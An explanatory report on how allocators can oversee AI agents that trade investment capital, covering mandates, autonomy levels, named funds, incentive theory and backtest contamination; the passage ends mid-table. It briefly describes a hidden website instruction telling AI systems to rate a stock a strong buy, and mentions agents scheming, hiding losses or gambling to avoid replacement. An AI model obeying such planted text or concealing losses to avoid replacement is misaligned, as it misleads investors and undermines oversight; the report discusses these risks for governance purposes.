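# Overseeing AI Agents That Manage Investment Capital: Mandates, Exposure Limits and Approvals

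## Investment mandates and the AI agents now working under them

Pension funds, endowments, family offices and other owners of capital usually hire outside firms to invest part of their money, under a written contract that sets out what the firms may do with it. Since 2025, a few of these firms have let artificial intelligence (AI) agents choose which securities to buy, how much of each to hold and when to trade. An agent here is an AI system that pursues an investment goal over many steps, using tools such as data feeds and order entry. Anyone who wants to oversee an agent has to work through the contracts and the institutions that check whether firms keep to them, both of which are much older than the agents.

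### The chain of delegation

The allocator owns the capital or represents its owner, hires managers and sets their terms. The manager is the firm that the allocator legally appoints to invest the money, and it remains the manager even if software makes every decision. To buy a stock for the account, the manager sends an order to a broker, which takes it to an exchange or finds a seller elsewhere. A custodian, usually a large bank, holds the account's securities and cash and exchanges one for the other when the trade settles, normally one business day later in the United States. An administrator keeps the account's books, values its holdings using outside prices, and reconciles its records with the manager's and the custodian's.

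| Party | What it sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Allocator | The manager's reports, and the custodian's records if it has arranged access | The whole relationship, by ending the contract or telling the custodian to ignore the manager's instructions; rarely a single order |
| Manager | The agent's inputs, logs, orders and positions | Any order before it leaves the firm, and the agent itself |
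| Broker | The orders that the manager sends to it, but not those sent to other brokers | An order that fails the broker's own checks |
| Custodian | Trades awaiting settlement, holdings and cash movements | A transfer that lacks proper authority |
| Administrator | Positions and prices, usually after the market closes | No trades, though it can dispute a valuation |

The manager has by far the best view but is also the party under supervision. The custodian and the administrator can give an independent account only of trades that have already happened. A broker sees an order in time to refuse it, but its checks mainly protect the broker and the market, and it may never have read the allocator's contract.

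All this describes a separate account, in which the allocator owns the securities directly. In a pooled fund, the allocator owns a share of the fund, the fund appoints the custodian and administrator, and the offering documents replace negotiated terms. An unhappy investor can do little except leave, on the fund's timetable. Phasic (2026), a Colorado firm whose private fund trades through what it calls agentic AI, lets investors withdraw quarterly. Holders of an exchange-traded fund (ETF) can sell their shares on any trading day.

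### Mandates, exposure and breaches

Two documents govern how the money is invested. The allocator's Investment Policy Statement (IPS) sets objectives and risk tolerance for the whole portfolio. A mandate sets out in writing the terms on which a manager may invest one account: its objective, permitted assets, limits and reporting. For instance, an IPS might allot a third of a pension fund to shares, and a mandate might give one manager part of that third to invest in large US companies. Most mandates also name a benchmark, usually a market index, against which the allocator judges the account's return.

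Exposure is the amount of money at stake in a position or a market. It is measured in two ways because managers can sell short, which means borrowing a stock and selling it, hoping to buy it back at a lower price. Gross exposure is long plus short positions, and net exposure is long minus short positions, each as a share of the account's value. For example, a hypothetical $100 million account with $90 million of stocks held long and $30 million sold short has a gross exposure of 120% and a net exposure of 60%. Net exposure roughly indicates how far the account will move with the market, and gross exposure shows how much it has at stake if the individual choices go wrong.

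Limits on such quantities can be hard or soft. No trade may cross a hard limit, while a manager may miss a soft target if it reports and justifies the miss. A breach occurs when the account is on the wrong side of a limit. Suppose the invented account has a hard limit of 5% in any one stock and holds $4.8 million of a particular company. If the agent buys another $400,000, the holding reaches 5.2%, and the manager has committed an active breach because a trade crossed the limit. If the agent does nothing and the stock rises by 10% while nothing else changes, the holding becomes $5.28 million in an account of $100.48 million, or about 5.25%. This is a passive breach, meaning one caused by prices or flows. A $10 million cash withdrawal by the allocator would also cause a passive breach, since $4.8 million is 5.3% of $90 million. Mandates commonly give the manager some days to cure a passive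 breach and make it pay for losses from an active one.

### What separates an agent from a quantitative fund

Much of what firms now sell as AI investing resembles what quantitative funds have done with computers for decades. In a conventional quantitative fund, people fix the rules in advance. A researcher might find that cheap stocks with rising profits tend to do well, write a formula that ranks companies on both measures, test it on past data and have a program buy the top fifty each month. Machine learning may set the weights in the formula, but people still choose the inputs, the objective and the order of the steps.

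An agent has more freedom than an ordinary script to choose its own steps. Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026), in *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, define an agent as goal-oriented software that uses tools, reasons over several steps and produces structured outputs. They add that an agent keeps track of its state between steps and changes its approach in response to intermediate results. In their experimental system, ordinary scripts calculate seven candidate estimates of a stock market's expected return, and a language model then picks or blends them and records its reasons. The model therefore judges which estimate suits current conditions, a decision that a quantitative researcher would once have made beforehand.

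Autonomy does not determine whether a program is an agent. A program that ranks stocks by a fixed formula and trades without asking anyone has a great deal of autonomy but is not an agent, and an agent can be quite constrained. A classification published in November 2025 by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, therefore grades investment agents on function, learning capability and governance as well as autonomy.

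### A scale of autonomy, L0 to L5

The most specific scale for autonomy alone comes from a 2025 working paper, *Investing in AI for Investing*, by Nazym Azimbayev and three co-authors. They modelled it on SAE J3016, the engineering standard that sorts self-driving cars into six levels. Ang and colleagues, all three of whom worked on the original paper, explain what L0, L3 and L5 mean for investing. The meanings of L1, L2 and L4 in the table below are inferred from the driving standard.

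| Level | In driving | In investing |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | No automation | A person performs the entire investment task |
| L1 | The car steers or controls its speed | Inferred: software helps with one task, such as summarising company filings |
| L2 | The car does both while the driver watches | Inferred: software handles several linked tasks while people direct and check the work |
| L3 | The car drives itself in some conditions, and the driver takes over on request | The system recommends within defined parameters, and a person approves |
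| L4 | The car needs no driver within defined conditions | Inferred: the system decides and trades within its mandate, with no approval of each trade |
| L5 | The car needs no driver anywhere | Full autonomy across all market conditions |

*The Self-Driving Portfolio* gives some support to the inference for L4. In the paper, the IPS serves as the "operational design domain", which for a self-driving car means the roads and weather in which it may operate. Ang and colleagues place their own system at L3 and L4 and treat the level as a matter of policy, because an allocator can move the same software down the scale by tightening the bounds in the IPS.

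The analogy with cars is less exact at L3. An L3 car drives without needing approval, and its driver takes over only when the car requests it. An L3 investment system, as Ang and colleagues describe it, waits for a person's approval. Someone who knows the standard from cars could easily assume that an L3 fund has more autonomy than it does.

Other scales number the same arrangement differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades all kinds of agents by the user's role, which from level 1 to level 5 is operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At level 5, the user can read activity logs and may have an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise change what the agent does. A fund whose staff approve every trade would be at L3 on the investment scale but level 4 on this one, so a manager who advertises a "level 4" agent without naming the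 scale tells an allocator very little.

### How many managers let AI decide

Only 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades in a February survey of 131 managers around the world, reported in *AI is boosting asset managers' investment operations* by the consultancy Mercer (2026). Some 55% had integrated AI into at least one investment process, 27% had a pilot or proof of concept, and 18% had done neither. Most used AI to save labour (73%) or as a partner that supplies insights and analysis (68%).

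Five per cent of the 131 firms surveyed is six or seven firms. *Moving Beyond the AI Pitch*, Mercer's guidance to allocators, puts the share that use AI for decision-making at 6%, or about eight firms. This difference matters much less than the breadth of the category, which includes semi-autonomous systems and systems that only recommend. The number of surveyed firms whose AI could place a trade without a person's agreement is therefore probably smaller still. Mercer also found that far fewer managers used AI in portfolio construction or trade execution than in research.

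The survey dates from early 2026, before several of the funds below had opened. Of the managers who answered, 91% planned to use more AI over the following twelve months, but this includes any use, such as a better tool for summarising documents. Data quality or access held back 69% of firms, and regulatory or compliance concerns held back 59%. Weak results may also be holding firms back, since only 8% reported a measurable improvement in returns.

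### Funds that run on agents, and funds that only use them for research

Many of the new "AI hedge funds" are research users. Hedgeweek's *AI powered hedge fund startups seek edge over industry giants* describes firms that use fleets of agents to screen companies and draft recommendations, while human portfolio managers make the final decisions. Epicenter Capital, led by the former Coatue trader Rahul Kishore, uses an in-house system named Eve for research, idea generation and portfolio monitoring, according to Hedgeweek's *AI takes centre stage at ex-Coatue trader’s new hedge fund*. These firms would be at about L1 or L2 on the investment scale. Ram Active Investments, a Swiss firm, used agentic AI to help create six of the seven strategies in its Hyperfold product, as Risk.net reported in *Ram AI’s quest to build an agentic multi-strat*, but this does not show that agents run those strategies.

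Poesis, a ten-person firm in Menlo Park, California, goes further. Its founders are Alex Popa, a former portfolio manager at Capital Group, and Charles Elkan, who once led machine learning at Goldman Sachs. According to *Goldman Sachs and Capital Group Veterans Will Open Poesis’s AI-Run Equity Strategy* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026), their first strategy, AI Clarity, has traded the founders' own money since August 2026, and they plan to admit outside investors in early 2027. The strategy holds 80 to 100 large US-listed stocks for about three years each, and can short equity indexes to cut exposure when markets are under stress. Agents research stocks, propose trades and help with timing, while Popa and his team set the risk framework and approve every trade, which makes AI Clarity an L3 system.

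AI Clarity fell by 0.3% in October, people familiar with its performance told reporters, compared with almost 1% for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. One month is far too short to tell skill from luck, especially for a strategy designed to hold stocks for three years. Poesis has also run a one-week experiment with fully autonomous agents, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by The Insider, a Russian-language outlet. AI Clarity does not operate that way.

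Abundance, a hedge fund firm in Palo Alto, California, comes closer to L4. Instacart co-founder Apoorva Mehta started it in 2025. Its agents search for ideas, pick stocks to hold long or sell short, size the positions and execute trades, according to an April 2026 Bloomberg story that News India Times ran as *Hedge Fund Launched By Instacart Co-Founder Has AI Call Shots*. Mehta said AI alone ran some of the stock-picking strategies, and others in preparation would keep some human involvement for now. The firm then had ten people and $100 million in seed equity, and mostly traded its own capital. Mehta also said its returns had beaten several indexes, but he would not name them, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Ken Griffin, the founder of the hedge fund firm Citadel, had argued a few months earlier that generative AI was not helping hedge funds beat the market.

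Phasic does take outside money through its MLX Fund, which it launched in August 2025. In February 2026 it invited additional qualified investors to join. Phasic calls its software an autonomous portfolio manager that adjusts positions in S&P 500 stocks independently, with controls before and after each trade to enforce investment limits. That description would put the software at L4, but it rests only on the firm's word. The firm's announcement gave neither the fund's size nor its returns.

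The public can already buy a similar product, though it is doubtful that it contains an agent. On 21 August 2026 the Californian adviser Ai Funds (2026) launched an ETF (ticker HIAI). Each week a model named BAILA reviews the portfolio, picking about 40 to 60 of the 1,000 most liquid US stocks and moving towards cash when it estimates that risk has risen. "[The] AI isn't helping a portfolio manager make decisions. It makes them," the chief executive, Tal Schwartz, told The Daily Upside in *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager*. The Daily Upside calls BAILA an agent, but Ai Funds calls it an investment model, dates it to 2019 and describes Bayesian statistics, machine learning and portfolio optimisation, all of which a conventional quantitative fund might use. The firm also mentions "oversight from our investment team" but does not say whether the team can veto a portfolio before it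 trades, which would determine whether BAILA is L3 or L4.

HIAI is also tiny, holding $0.51 million four days after its launch, according to the fact sheet *HIAI* (Pensions & Investments, 2026). Ai Funds cites hundreds of millions of dollars, but that money follows BAILA through model portfolios, which are lists of holdings that other advisers apply to their clients' accounts.

Another firm, FINQ, has two ETFs with "AI-Managed" in their names. Its *Supplement to the Summary Prospectuses* (2026) adds a second human portfolio manager to the one already named in the prospectuses. US fund disclosure rules require funds to name the people primarily responsible for day-to-day management, so the filing is little evidence of who or what picks the stocks, though it does give investors a person to ask.

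The boldest claim came from Lumenai Investments of Stamford, Connecticut, which in April 2026 announced what it believed to be the first institutional hedge fund with an agentic architecture, a global long-short equity fund due to start on or around 1 June. Its *Lumenai to Launch First Fully Agentic AI Hedge Fund* (2026) presents the agents as decision-makers that originate, evaluate and risk-manage ideas. But the disclosures state that human portfolio managers and risk staff "retain ultimate responsibility for Fund oversight" and that the fund was not yet accepting investments. There appears to have been no report of a launch since, and until there is one, the fund is best counted as a plan.

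## How overseeing an agent differs from overseeing a human manager

An allocator hires a manager because the manager knows more about some market, and has trouble judging the manager's work for the same reason. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to someone who is better informed and may want different things. The "agent" in that literature is usually a person or a firm, but in this report the word means only an AI system. Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter, in *Portfolio Performance and Agency*, divide the problem into two parts. The investor cannot see how much effort the manager puts into research, and cannot be sure that the manager will use the results in the investor's interest.

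Large investment firms have incentive problems at two levels. *Delegated Asset Management, Investment Mandates, and Capital Immobility* (He and Xiong, 2008) describes the first, between investors and the fund company, which earns a fee on assets and attracts new money after good returns. The second is between the company and the individual who picks the investments, most of whose pay is typically a performance bonus. When an AI agent picks the investments, the first level is unchanged, but software replaces the employee at the second.

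### Pay, careers and professional sanctions

A performance fee gives the manager a share of the gains, often only those above a benchmark. Even with a human manager, raising the fee can fail to increase effort. Suppose the invented $100 million account pays its manager 10% of any outperformance, and the manager puts $20 million into stocks that differ from the benchmark. If they beat it by 5%, the account gains an extra $1 million and the manager earns $100,000. The allocator then doubles the fee to 20%, hoping for harder work. The manager can respond by doing the same research and halving the bet to $10 million. The account then gains only $500,000, while the manager still earns $100,000, with no change in the risk to the manager's income. Dybvig and colleagues warn that unrestricted trading may let a manager undo a fee's incentive completely, so their optimal contract specifies the permitted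 portfolios as well as the fee.

An AI agent doesn't receive the incentive fee that a human manager earns. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt points out that incentive pay relies on self-interest, which an AI system arguably lacks. Developers could program an agent to care about its own earnings, but that would create the conflict of interest that the fee is meant to resolve.

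Even an agent that did respond to pay might respond badly. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) finds that when a principal pays for outcomes but disagrees with the agent about which actions lead to them, ignoring the disagreement may result in a poor contract or a rejected one. It proposes offering varied contracts and inferring the agent's beliefs from its choices. But this method assumes that the principal knows which actions really lead to which outcomes, and no allocator knows that about markets.

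The fee still influences the firm, which can now save money by skimping on the model, much as a lazy employee skimps on research. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) cites work by Sreenivas and Larson on this kind of choice, in which the party doing the task picks both a technology and a level of effort, such as a budget of tokens, the small units of text that model providers charge for. Suppose the manager of the invented account can save $240,000 a year by switching to a cheaper model. The firm receives 20% of the gains, so it comes out ahead unless the switch costs the account more than $1.2 million a year. That is 1.2% of the account, and the allocator would have trouble noticing a loss of that size.

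Fees can also encourage hidden risk. He and Xiong study investments that usually earn a little but occasionally lose a lot, such as selling other investors insurance against a crash. Suppose the invented account earns $1 million in each of 59 months and loses $70 million in the sixtieth. A manager who collects 20% of each month's gain, and never has to repay it, receives $11.8 million from a strategy that lost $11 million before fees. Stracca's survey of the theory, *Delegated Portfolio Management* (2006), treats this limited liability as one of the field's main topics.

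An agent has no bonus to collect, but its developers can accidentally lead it to the same trades. If they test several versions over a few calm years and keep the one with the steadiest profits, they may well pick one that sells crash insurance. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the general pattern, in which an AI system pushes whatever its designers left out of the objective to an extreme value.

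Co-investment, in which the manager's owners put their own money into the strategy, is a better defence against hidden risk because the owners share the losses. It gives the people who set the agent's limits a reason to be careful. At Poesis, for example, the founders were the first to invest in the firm's strategy. Co-investment does not affect the agent directly, and it helps little if the owners do not understand the risk either.

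Reputation and the threat of dismissal also influence an agent through the firm that runs it. Losing a client may end a human portfolio manager's career, but an agent dismissed by one client may go on trading for the firm's others. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* states that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, can respond to it. An allocator could test this by running the same cases with and without an instruction that threatens to replace the agent after a loss. If the agent's trades did not change, the threat would be useless. If they did, the allocator would have to worry that the agent might hide a loss or gamble to recover it to avoid being replaced, as some human traders have.

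Professional sanctions likewise need a person or firm to punish. The CFA Institute's code of conduct requires members to have a reasonable basis for every investment action. *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), a post on the institute's blog, argues that this duty still applies when a machine initiates the trade, but that the evidence for a reasonable basis then lies in the system's design rather than in the individual trade. The post cites the quantitative firm Two Sigma, which settled US Securities and Exchange Commission charges for $90 million in January 2025. One of its researchers had altered live trading models without adequate oversight for nearly four years.

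Kolt objects more broadly that all these remedies address disloyalty, when an AI agent's failures are often failures of competence. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) takes the opposite view, that such failures are agency losses in the economist's sense, and cites scheming and self-preservation by language models. The disagreement matters less to an allocator than it might seem, because even on the second view, better reward signals are not enough. They have not stopped self-preservation goals from emerging.

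### Why constraints carry more of the weight

Economists have several explanations for why allocators restrict managers they have chosen for their skill. *Delegated portfolio management* (Bhattacharya and Pfleiderer, 1985) presents an early model. As He and Xiong summarise it, the manager gathers information and reports it to the principal, who invests. Penalties for departing from a benchmark can induce the manager to report truthfully.

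He and Xiong instead let the manager invest, and find a reason to keep the mandate narrow. In their model, a market rises or falls with equal probability, and the manager forecasts it correctly with probability 0.5 + *k* + *e*, where *k* is the manager's existing knowledge and *e* is the improvement from hard work. With invented values of 0.05 for *k* and 0.10 for *e*, a hard-working manager is right 65% of the time and a lazy one 55%, so a good result is 1.18 times as likely from the hard worker. If half of the manager's trades are in outside markets, where they succeed 60% of the time without any work, the success rates become 62.5% and 57.5%, and the ratio falls to 1.09. Good results are then weaker evidence of effort, and the allocator has to pay more to encourage it. He and Xiong conclude that only exceptionally talented managers should have broad mandates.

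Evidence from mutual funds fits the idea that restrictions make up for weak discipline from other sources. Almazan, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Why constrain your mutual fund manager?*, studied US domestic equity funds from 1994 to 2000. Restrictions were more common in funds that had more inside directors on the board, had a more experienced manager, were run by a team, or did not belong to a large group. Plausibly, inside directors supervise less strictly, and an experienced manager has less of a career left to protect. By that reasoning, an agent should face tighter restrictions than any person because it has no career to protect.

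The same study found similar risk-adjusted returns at funds with many restrictions and funds with few. In *Investment Restrictions and Fund Performance*, Clifford, Fulkerson and colleagues (2014) found that mutual funds did not perform better after loosening their restrictions, and doubted that the restrictions had been binding. A limit doesn't reduce returns if a human manager never approaches it, but an agent that searches thousands of possible portfolios may run up against the same limit every day. The record of human funds is therefore a poor guide to how much limits would reduce an agent's returns.

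Constraints are easier to enforce on an agent, however. He and Xiong assume that a contract cannot depend on the manager's positions, because people can hide them, as the rogue traders Nick Leeson and Jérôme Kerviel did for long periods. An agent that can trade only through one order system cannot hide a position from that system, and ordinary software can check each order before it is sent. But a trader can still obey a limit while defeating its purpose. *Leverage Constraints and Asset Prices* cites research suggesting that mutual funds shift to riskier assets when borrowing limits constrain them. An agent could do the same without anyone intending it.

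### Replacing the interview and the key-person clause

Before hiring a manager, allocators interview the people who will manage the money. Many also negotiate a key-person clause, which lets the allocator withdraw or stop new investment if a named individual leaves. Neither the interview nor the clause works on an agent. A language model can produce a sensible investment philosophy that has little to do with how it trades, so an allocator learns more by interviewing the people who built the agent and watching how it handles test cases.

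The nearest equivalent to the named individual is the agent's configuration: its model version, settings, prompts, tools and data sources. A change to any of these may change the agent's behaviour even if the fund's name and staff stay the same. Ang and colleagues record all of this for their experimental system, including the settings that control randomness, and keep the model version fixed during each review cycle. They recommend archiving the exact prompts and outputs behind every decision and periodically retesting the agents on a fixed set of cases. One of their agents can rewrite the code and prompts of the others, but a person must approve any change above a "materiality threshold", and the agent may not change the files that contain the IPS.

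An allocator could build a substitute clause from these practices:

1. The manager lists the agent's configuration in a schedule to the contract, together with the people who may change it.
2. Before funding, the manager runs the agent several times on an agreed set of cases, and both sides record the range of results.
3. The manager gives notice of any change to the schedule and runs the cases again.
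4. If the results fall outside the recorded range, the agent may not open new positions until the allocator agrees to the change. The same applies if the model's provider withdraws it.

Suppose the original agent kept between 4% and 6% of the portfolio in cash on average in the invented account's test cases, and after an update it keeps 11%. The agent has crossed no limit, and the update may even be an improvement, but the clause applies because the allocator no longer employs the manager it chose.

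The trigger should depend on the test results, not the size of the edit. *The Self-Driving Portfolio: Promise, Pitfalls, and the Practitioner Gap*, a July 2026 critique of Ang and colleagues on the CFA Institute's blog, cites research on "prompt drift", in which small changes to an agent's instructions cause disproportionately large changes in its behaviour. A threshold based on the number of altered lines would miss such changes. A conventional key-person clause is still worth having for the engineers and risk staff named in the schedule, since they decide how the agent is developed.

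### What is harder and what is easier

An agent can place a long series of bad orders before a person reads the first one. Hiring more people to monitor it is only a partial solution. Kolt cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who argue that it is circular to ask people to monitor a system meant to outperform them. Other AI systems can do some of the monitoring, but they can make the same kinds of error.

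A firm can also run many copies of an agent, so one mistake may appear in every client's account at once. This risk is separate from the tendency of different firms' agents to trade alike. Some AI agents also create subagents. Under the common law of agency, a human agent can usually appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency, and Kolt suggests that this rule might be adapted for AI. For an investment account, the manager would then state in advance which subagents the agent may create and what they may do.

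An agent can make different decisions when it is run twice on the same inputs. Ang and colleagues note that this happens even with a model's randomness set to zero, because the result can depend on the hardware and on how the provider groups requests. A single successful test therefore shows only one of the possible results, and the range of possible results changes if the outside provider updates the model.

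An agent can also be manipulated through the text it reads. A company's website could contain a sentence, invisible to human visitors, that instructs AI systems to rate the company's shares a strong buy. An agent that reads the site may follow the instruction, whereas an analyst who found it would distrust the company. A formula that uses only prices and accounts would never encounter it.

An agent can leave a far more complete record than a human manager. The firm running the agent can log every input, tool call, stated reason and order, whereas a human manager's reasons are mostly found in memos and people's memories. The firm owns the logs, though, so an allocator needs a contractual right to see them. The agent's stated reasons may also differ from what actually produced its decisions.

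Replaying past decisions is even more useful. An allocator can ask the agent to decide a past case, then change one fact and ask again, a hundred times if needed. A human manager would remember the earlier answers. The agent's answers will vary somewhat between runs, and exact replay becomes impossible once the provider retires the model.

Agents do not tire, and can read the five-hundredth company report of the day as closely as the first, but their performance can still vary with market conditions. The critique on the CFA Institute's blog cites a 2025 study by Voronina and colleagues in which portfolios built with language models did well in stable markets but worse in volatile ones, when an allocator most needs the agent to be reliable.

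| | Human manager | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Performance fee | Rewards the person who decides | Rewards the firm that runs the agent |
| Dismissal | Threatens a career | Costs the firm revenue; other copies may keep trading |
| Limits | Rely partly on honest reporting | Software can check every order |
| Assessment | Interviews and references | Interviews with its builders, and repeated test cases |
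| Continuity | Key-person clause | Notice and retesting when the configuration changes |
| Consistency | Tires, but seldom changes approach overnight | Does not tire, but identical runs can differ |
| Records | Memos, messages and memory | Full logs, if the firm keeps and shares them |
| Misleading text | Usually recognises a planted instruction | May follow it |

### Whether one document can govern both

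Ang and colleagues claim that the IPS that constrains human portfolio managers can also constrain agents, and that this "requires no new governance infrastructure". The claim is plausible because institutional investors already have an IPS, their trustees understand it, and its numerical limits do not depend on who makes the decision. A tracking error of 7% exceeds a ceiling of 6% whether a person or a program chose the portfolio. The claim is more plausible while agents remain closely supervised parts of a human process, which Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, considers the most likely arrangement in the near term.

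Ang and colleagues support this with a single illustrative run. Their agents allocated a portfolio among 18 asset classes, with an expected tracking error of 2.41%, below the hard limit of 6%. The portfolio missed two soft targets. Expected volatility was 7.54%, below the intended band of 8% to 12%, and the worst fall in a historical simulation was 25.6%, just beyond the 25% target. Both misses were small, and the procedure requires the agents to report such misses to the investment committee. But the run involved no live trading, and a slow decision about broad asset classes is easier to oversee than an agent that trades individual stocks all day.

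Soft targets also constrain an agent less than they constrain a human manager. A human manager who misses one has to defend the decision to the client, which is unpleasant enough to discourage casual misses. A language model can write a persuasive justification in seconds, as often as required, so having to explain a miss does little to deter it. The allocator could restore some of the deterrent by limiting the number of misses per quarter or by requiring a named person at the firm to sign each explanation.

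An agent also has to interpret the document, and may misread it. The critique on the CFA Institute's blog describes how one misreading of a policy statement could pass through a chain of agents, each treating the previous one's output as fact. Reviewing agents may not catch the error, particularly if they use the same underlying model. A written limit is reliable only when fixed software outside the agent enforces it.

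The experimental system relies on governance measures that an ordinary investment policy statement (IPS) doesn't mention: fixed model versions, archived prompts, retesting and approval of code changes.

An investment mandate leaves some things out on purpose, because the people who write it expect a professional to fill the gaps. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) links incomplete objectives in AI to the principal-agent problem that economists study in people. A human manager has professional habits and a sense of what the client would dislike, and can call the client when unsure. An AI agent may have none of these unless someone supplies them.

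The claim is therefore right about numerical limits, but wrong if it means that the document needs no changes. Suppose that, besides its 5% cap on each stock, the invented account's mandate includes an instruction to "avoid undue concentration in related companies". The cap works for an agent as written, but the instruction does not. An agent could buy ten suppliers of the same chipmaker at 4.9% each, leaving 49% of the account dependent on one customer without any order breaching the cap. A human manager would probably have asked the allocator what "related" meant well before that point. For an agent, the allocator has to define the term in advance and set a numerical limit on the group's combined share of the account.

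## Checking an agent's record and claims before funding it

A manager who offers an AI agent will usually show the allocator a backtest, a simulation of how the strategy would have traded in the past. Backtests overstated the performance of quantitative strategies long before language models existed. One cause is look-ahead bias, which occurs when a backtest uses information that was not available at the time simulated. For example, a program might trade on 31 March using first-quarter profits that the company only published in May. A careful researcher can correct such errors in the data, but with a language model, later information is also inside the model itself, where it is hard to find or delete.

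### Why backtests of language models mislead

A language model is trained on text written up to a cutoff date, which includes both each day's news and later articles that explain what happened next. For example, on 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave the model Llama-3.3-70B only Kodak's name, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the shares had gone up or down. The model put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up". A backtest that included the loan announcement would have counted this as a successful forecast, even though the model could give the same answer without the announcement.

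Telling the model to ignore later events does not work. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in particular quarters and told it to use no information from after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% for later ones. For quarters after its training cutoff of October 2023, its accuracy was 40%. The paper also proves that once a model has learned an outcome, a correct "forecast" is equally consistent with skill and with memory, so a longer backtest cannot distinguish them.

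A model's memory of past markets can greatly inflate an agent's trading results. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o in two six-month periods, one in 2021 and one in late 2024, after the model's training cutoff. The market rose by about 13% to 14% in each period, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later one. The periods may have differed in which stocks rose and why, so the lack of memorized information may not explain the whole drop. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues altered the news, prices and company accounts that the agents received, and 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same, which also suggests that the agents relied on memory.

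Michael Sury, who teaches finance at the University of Texas at Austin, describes a classroom example of this problem in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. His students tested a strategy that "predicted" Nvidia's 2023 rise almost perfectly but failed just after the model's training cutoff. Sury thinks the problem is smaller when a model only measures a feature of a text, such as how evasive a chief financial officer sounds, because the answer depends less directly on what the shares did next.

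Many researchers also neglect the older precautions. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies of trading agents. Only 50 reported splitting their data into earlier and later periods, 47 reported trading costs, and 48 reported a control for survivorship bias, the error of testing only on companies that still exist.

### Partial remedies

One remedy is to record when each piece of evidence became available and withhold it from the agent until then. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPM*, built a test environment that works this way. The agent can see a quarterly report once the US regulator's filing system accepts it, and a news story 30 minutes after publication. Economic statistics appear as first published, without later revisions. This stops the test environment from giving the agent information from after the simulated date, but it doesn't remove such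 information from the model's training data.

Another way to keep a model from relying on what it remembers is to hide names and dates in the test data. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) replaces Apple with "STOCK_0026" and removes the names of its products and executives from the news. Over the first seven months of 2025, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio (return divided by volatility) of 1.40, compared with 0.64 for an S&P 500 fund. Its advantage shrank in a longer test that included the steadily rising market of 2024. Jeon and Lee also shuffled the system's scores among the stocks at random, which eliminated their predictive power. They take this as evidence that the signal was genuine, but shuffling would also destroy a memorised signal.

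Disguises also fail more often than one might expect. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from a furniture company's call with investors, leaving mostly generic remarks about backlogs and production delays. GPT-4o still identified the company (Ethan Allen), the quarter and the year. It also recognised Apple, Meta and Microsoft in all of their disguised calls. Removing more detail makes recognition harder but also removes evidence that the agent needs. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites research in which losing this evidence did more damage than the look-ahead bias that the disguise was meant to prevent.

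Researchers can also train a model only on text from before the period they want to test. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares such models with versions exposed to later text. Exposure raised the Sharpe ratio of one model's portfolio from 3.20 to 3.65 and another's from 0.86 to 1.46, so look-ahead bias accounted for about an eighth of the first inflated figure and two-fifths of the second. Training a model from scratch is expensive, and a manager's agent probably runs on a much larger commercial model. A good result with a small, date-limited model supports the strategy's design but provides little evidence about the agent on offer.

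*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) presents FinCAD, a cheaper method that reduces the influence of memory while the model is running. It finds a prompt that brings out what the model has memorised, then weakens the effect of that material on the model's answers. The correction is strongest for companies and dates that the model recalls with confidence. Across eleven models, the correlation between rankings before and after the cutoff rose from 0.779 to 0.846. This makes a backtest somewhat better for choosing between models, but it does not show that any of them can make money.

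Testing an agent on the period after its model's training cutoff prevents the model from relying on remembered outcomes, and is the only remedy for the memory problem that an allocator should accept as evidence of skill. However, this period is short, especially for the newest models. Developers can also introduce their own hindsight by adjusting the agent's instructions until the test results look good. If the manager upgrades to a model with a later cutoff, results from before the new cutoff are no longer valid evidence of the new model's skill.

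An allocator can at least find out how badly a backtest is contaminated. In a general test, Gao and colleagues ask the Kodak question about every company and date in the backtest, then check whether the model's forecasts are more accurate where its recall is stronger. Llama-3.3-70B's forecasts were, and a one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened the link between the model's reading of a headline and the next day's return by about a third. The effect disappeared in 2024, after the model's cutoff. The test needs the probabilities behind the model's answers, which some providers do not reveal, but a manager could approximate them by asking each question many times. A clean result is still weak evidence that a backtest is uncontaminated, because a different prompt might bring out memories that this one missed.

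### How long a record has to be

A live record has no look-ahead bias, but years of returns are needed to tell skill from luck. The usual measure of skill against a benchmark is the information ratio (IR), which is the account's average yearly return in excess of its benchmark, divided by the tracking error. Tracking error is the standard deviation of that excess return. An account that beats its benchmark by 3% a year on average with a tracking error of 6% has an IR of 0.5.

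Over *T* years, the expected excess return adds up in proportion to *T*, while the random variation around it grows only with the square root of *T*. Dividing one by the other gives the t-statistic, which measures how far a result stands out from chance:

*t* ≈ IR × √*T*

Statisticians conventionally look for a *t* of about 2, which an account with no skill would reach by luck about once in 44 tries. Rearranging the formula gives *T* = (2 / IR)². After *T* years, a skilled manager has only a 50% chance of having reached 2, because bad luck can offset skill. The last column shows the years needed for an 80% chance.

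| True IR | Years until the expected *t* is 2 | Years for an 80% chance of reaching 2 |
|---|---|---|
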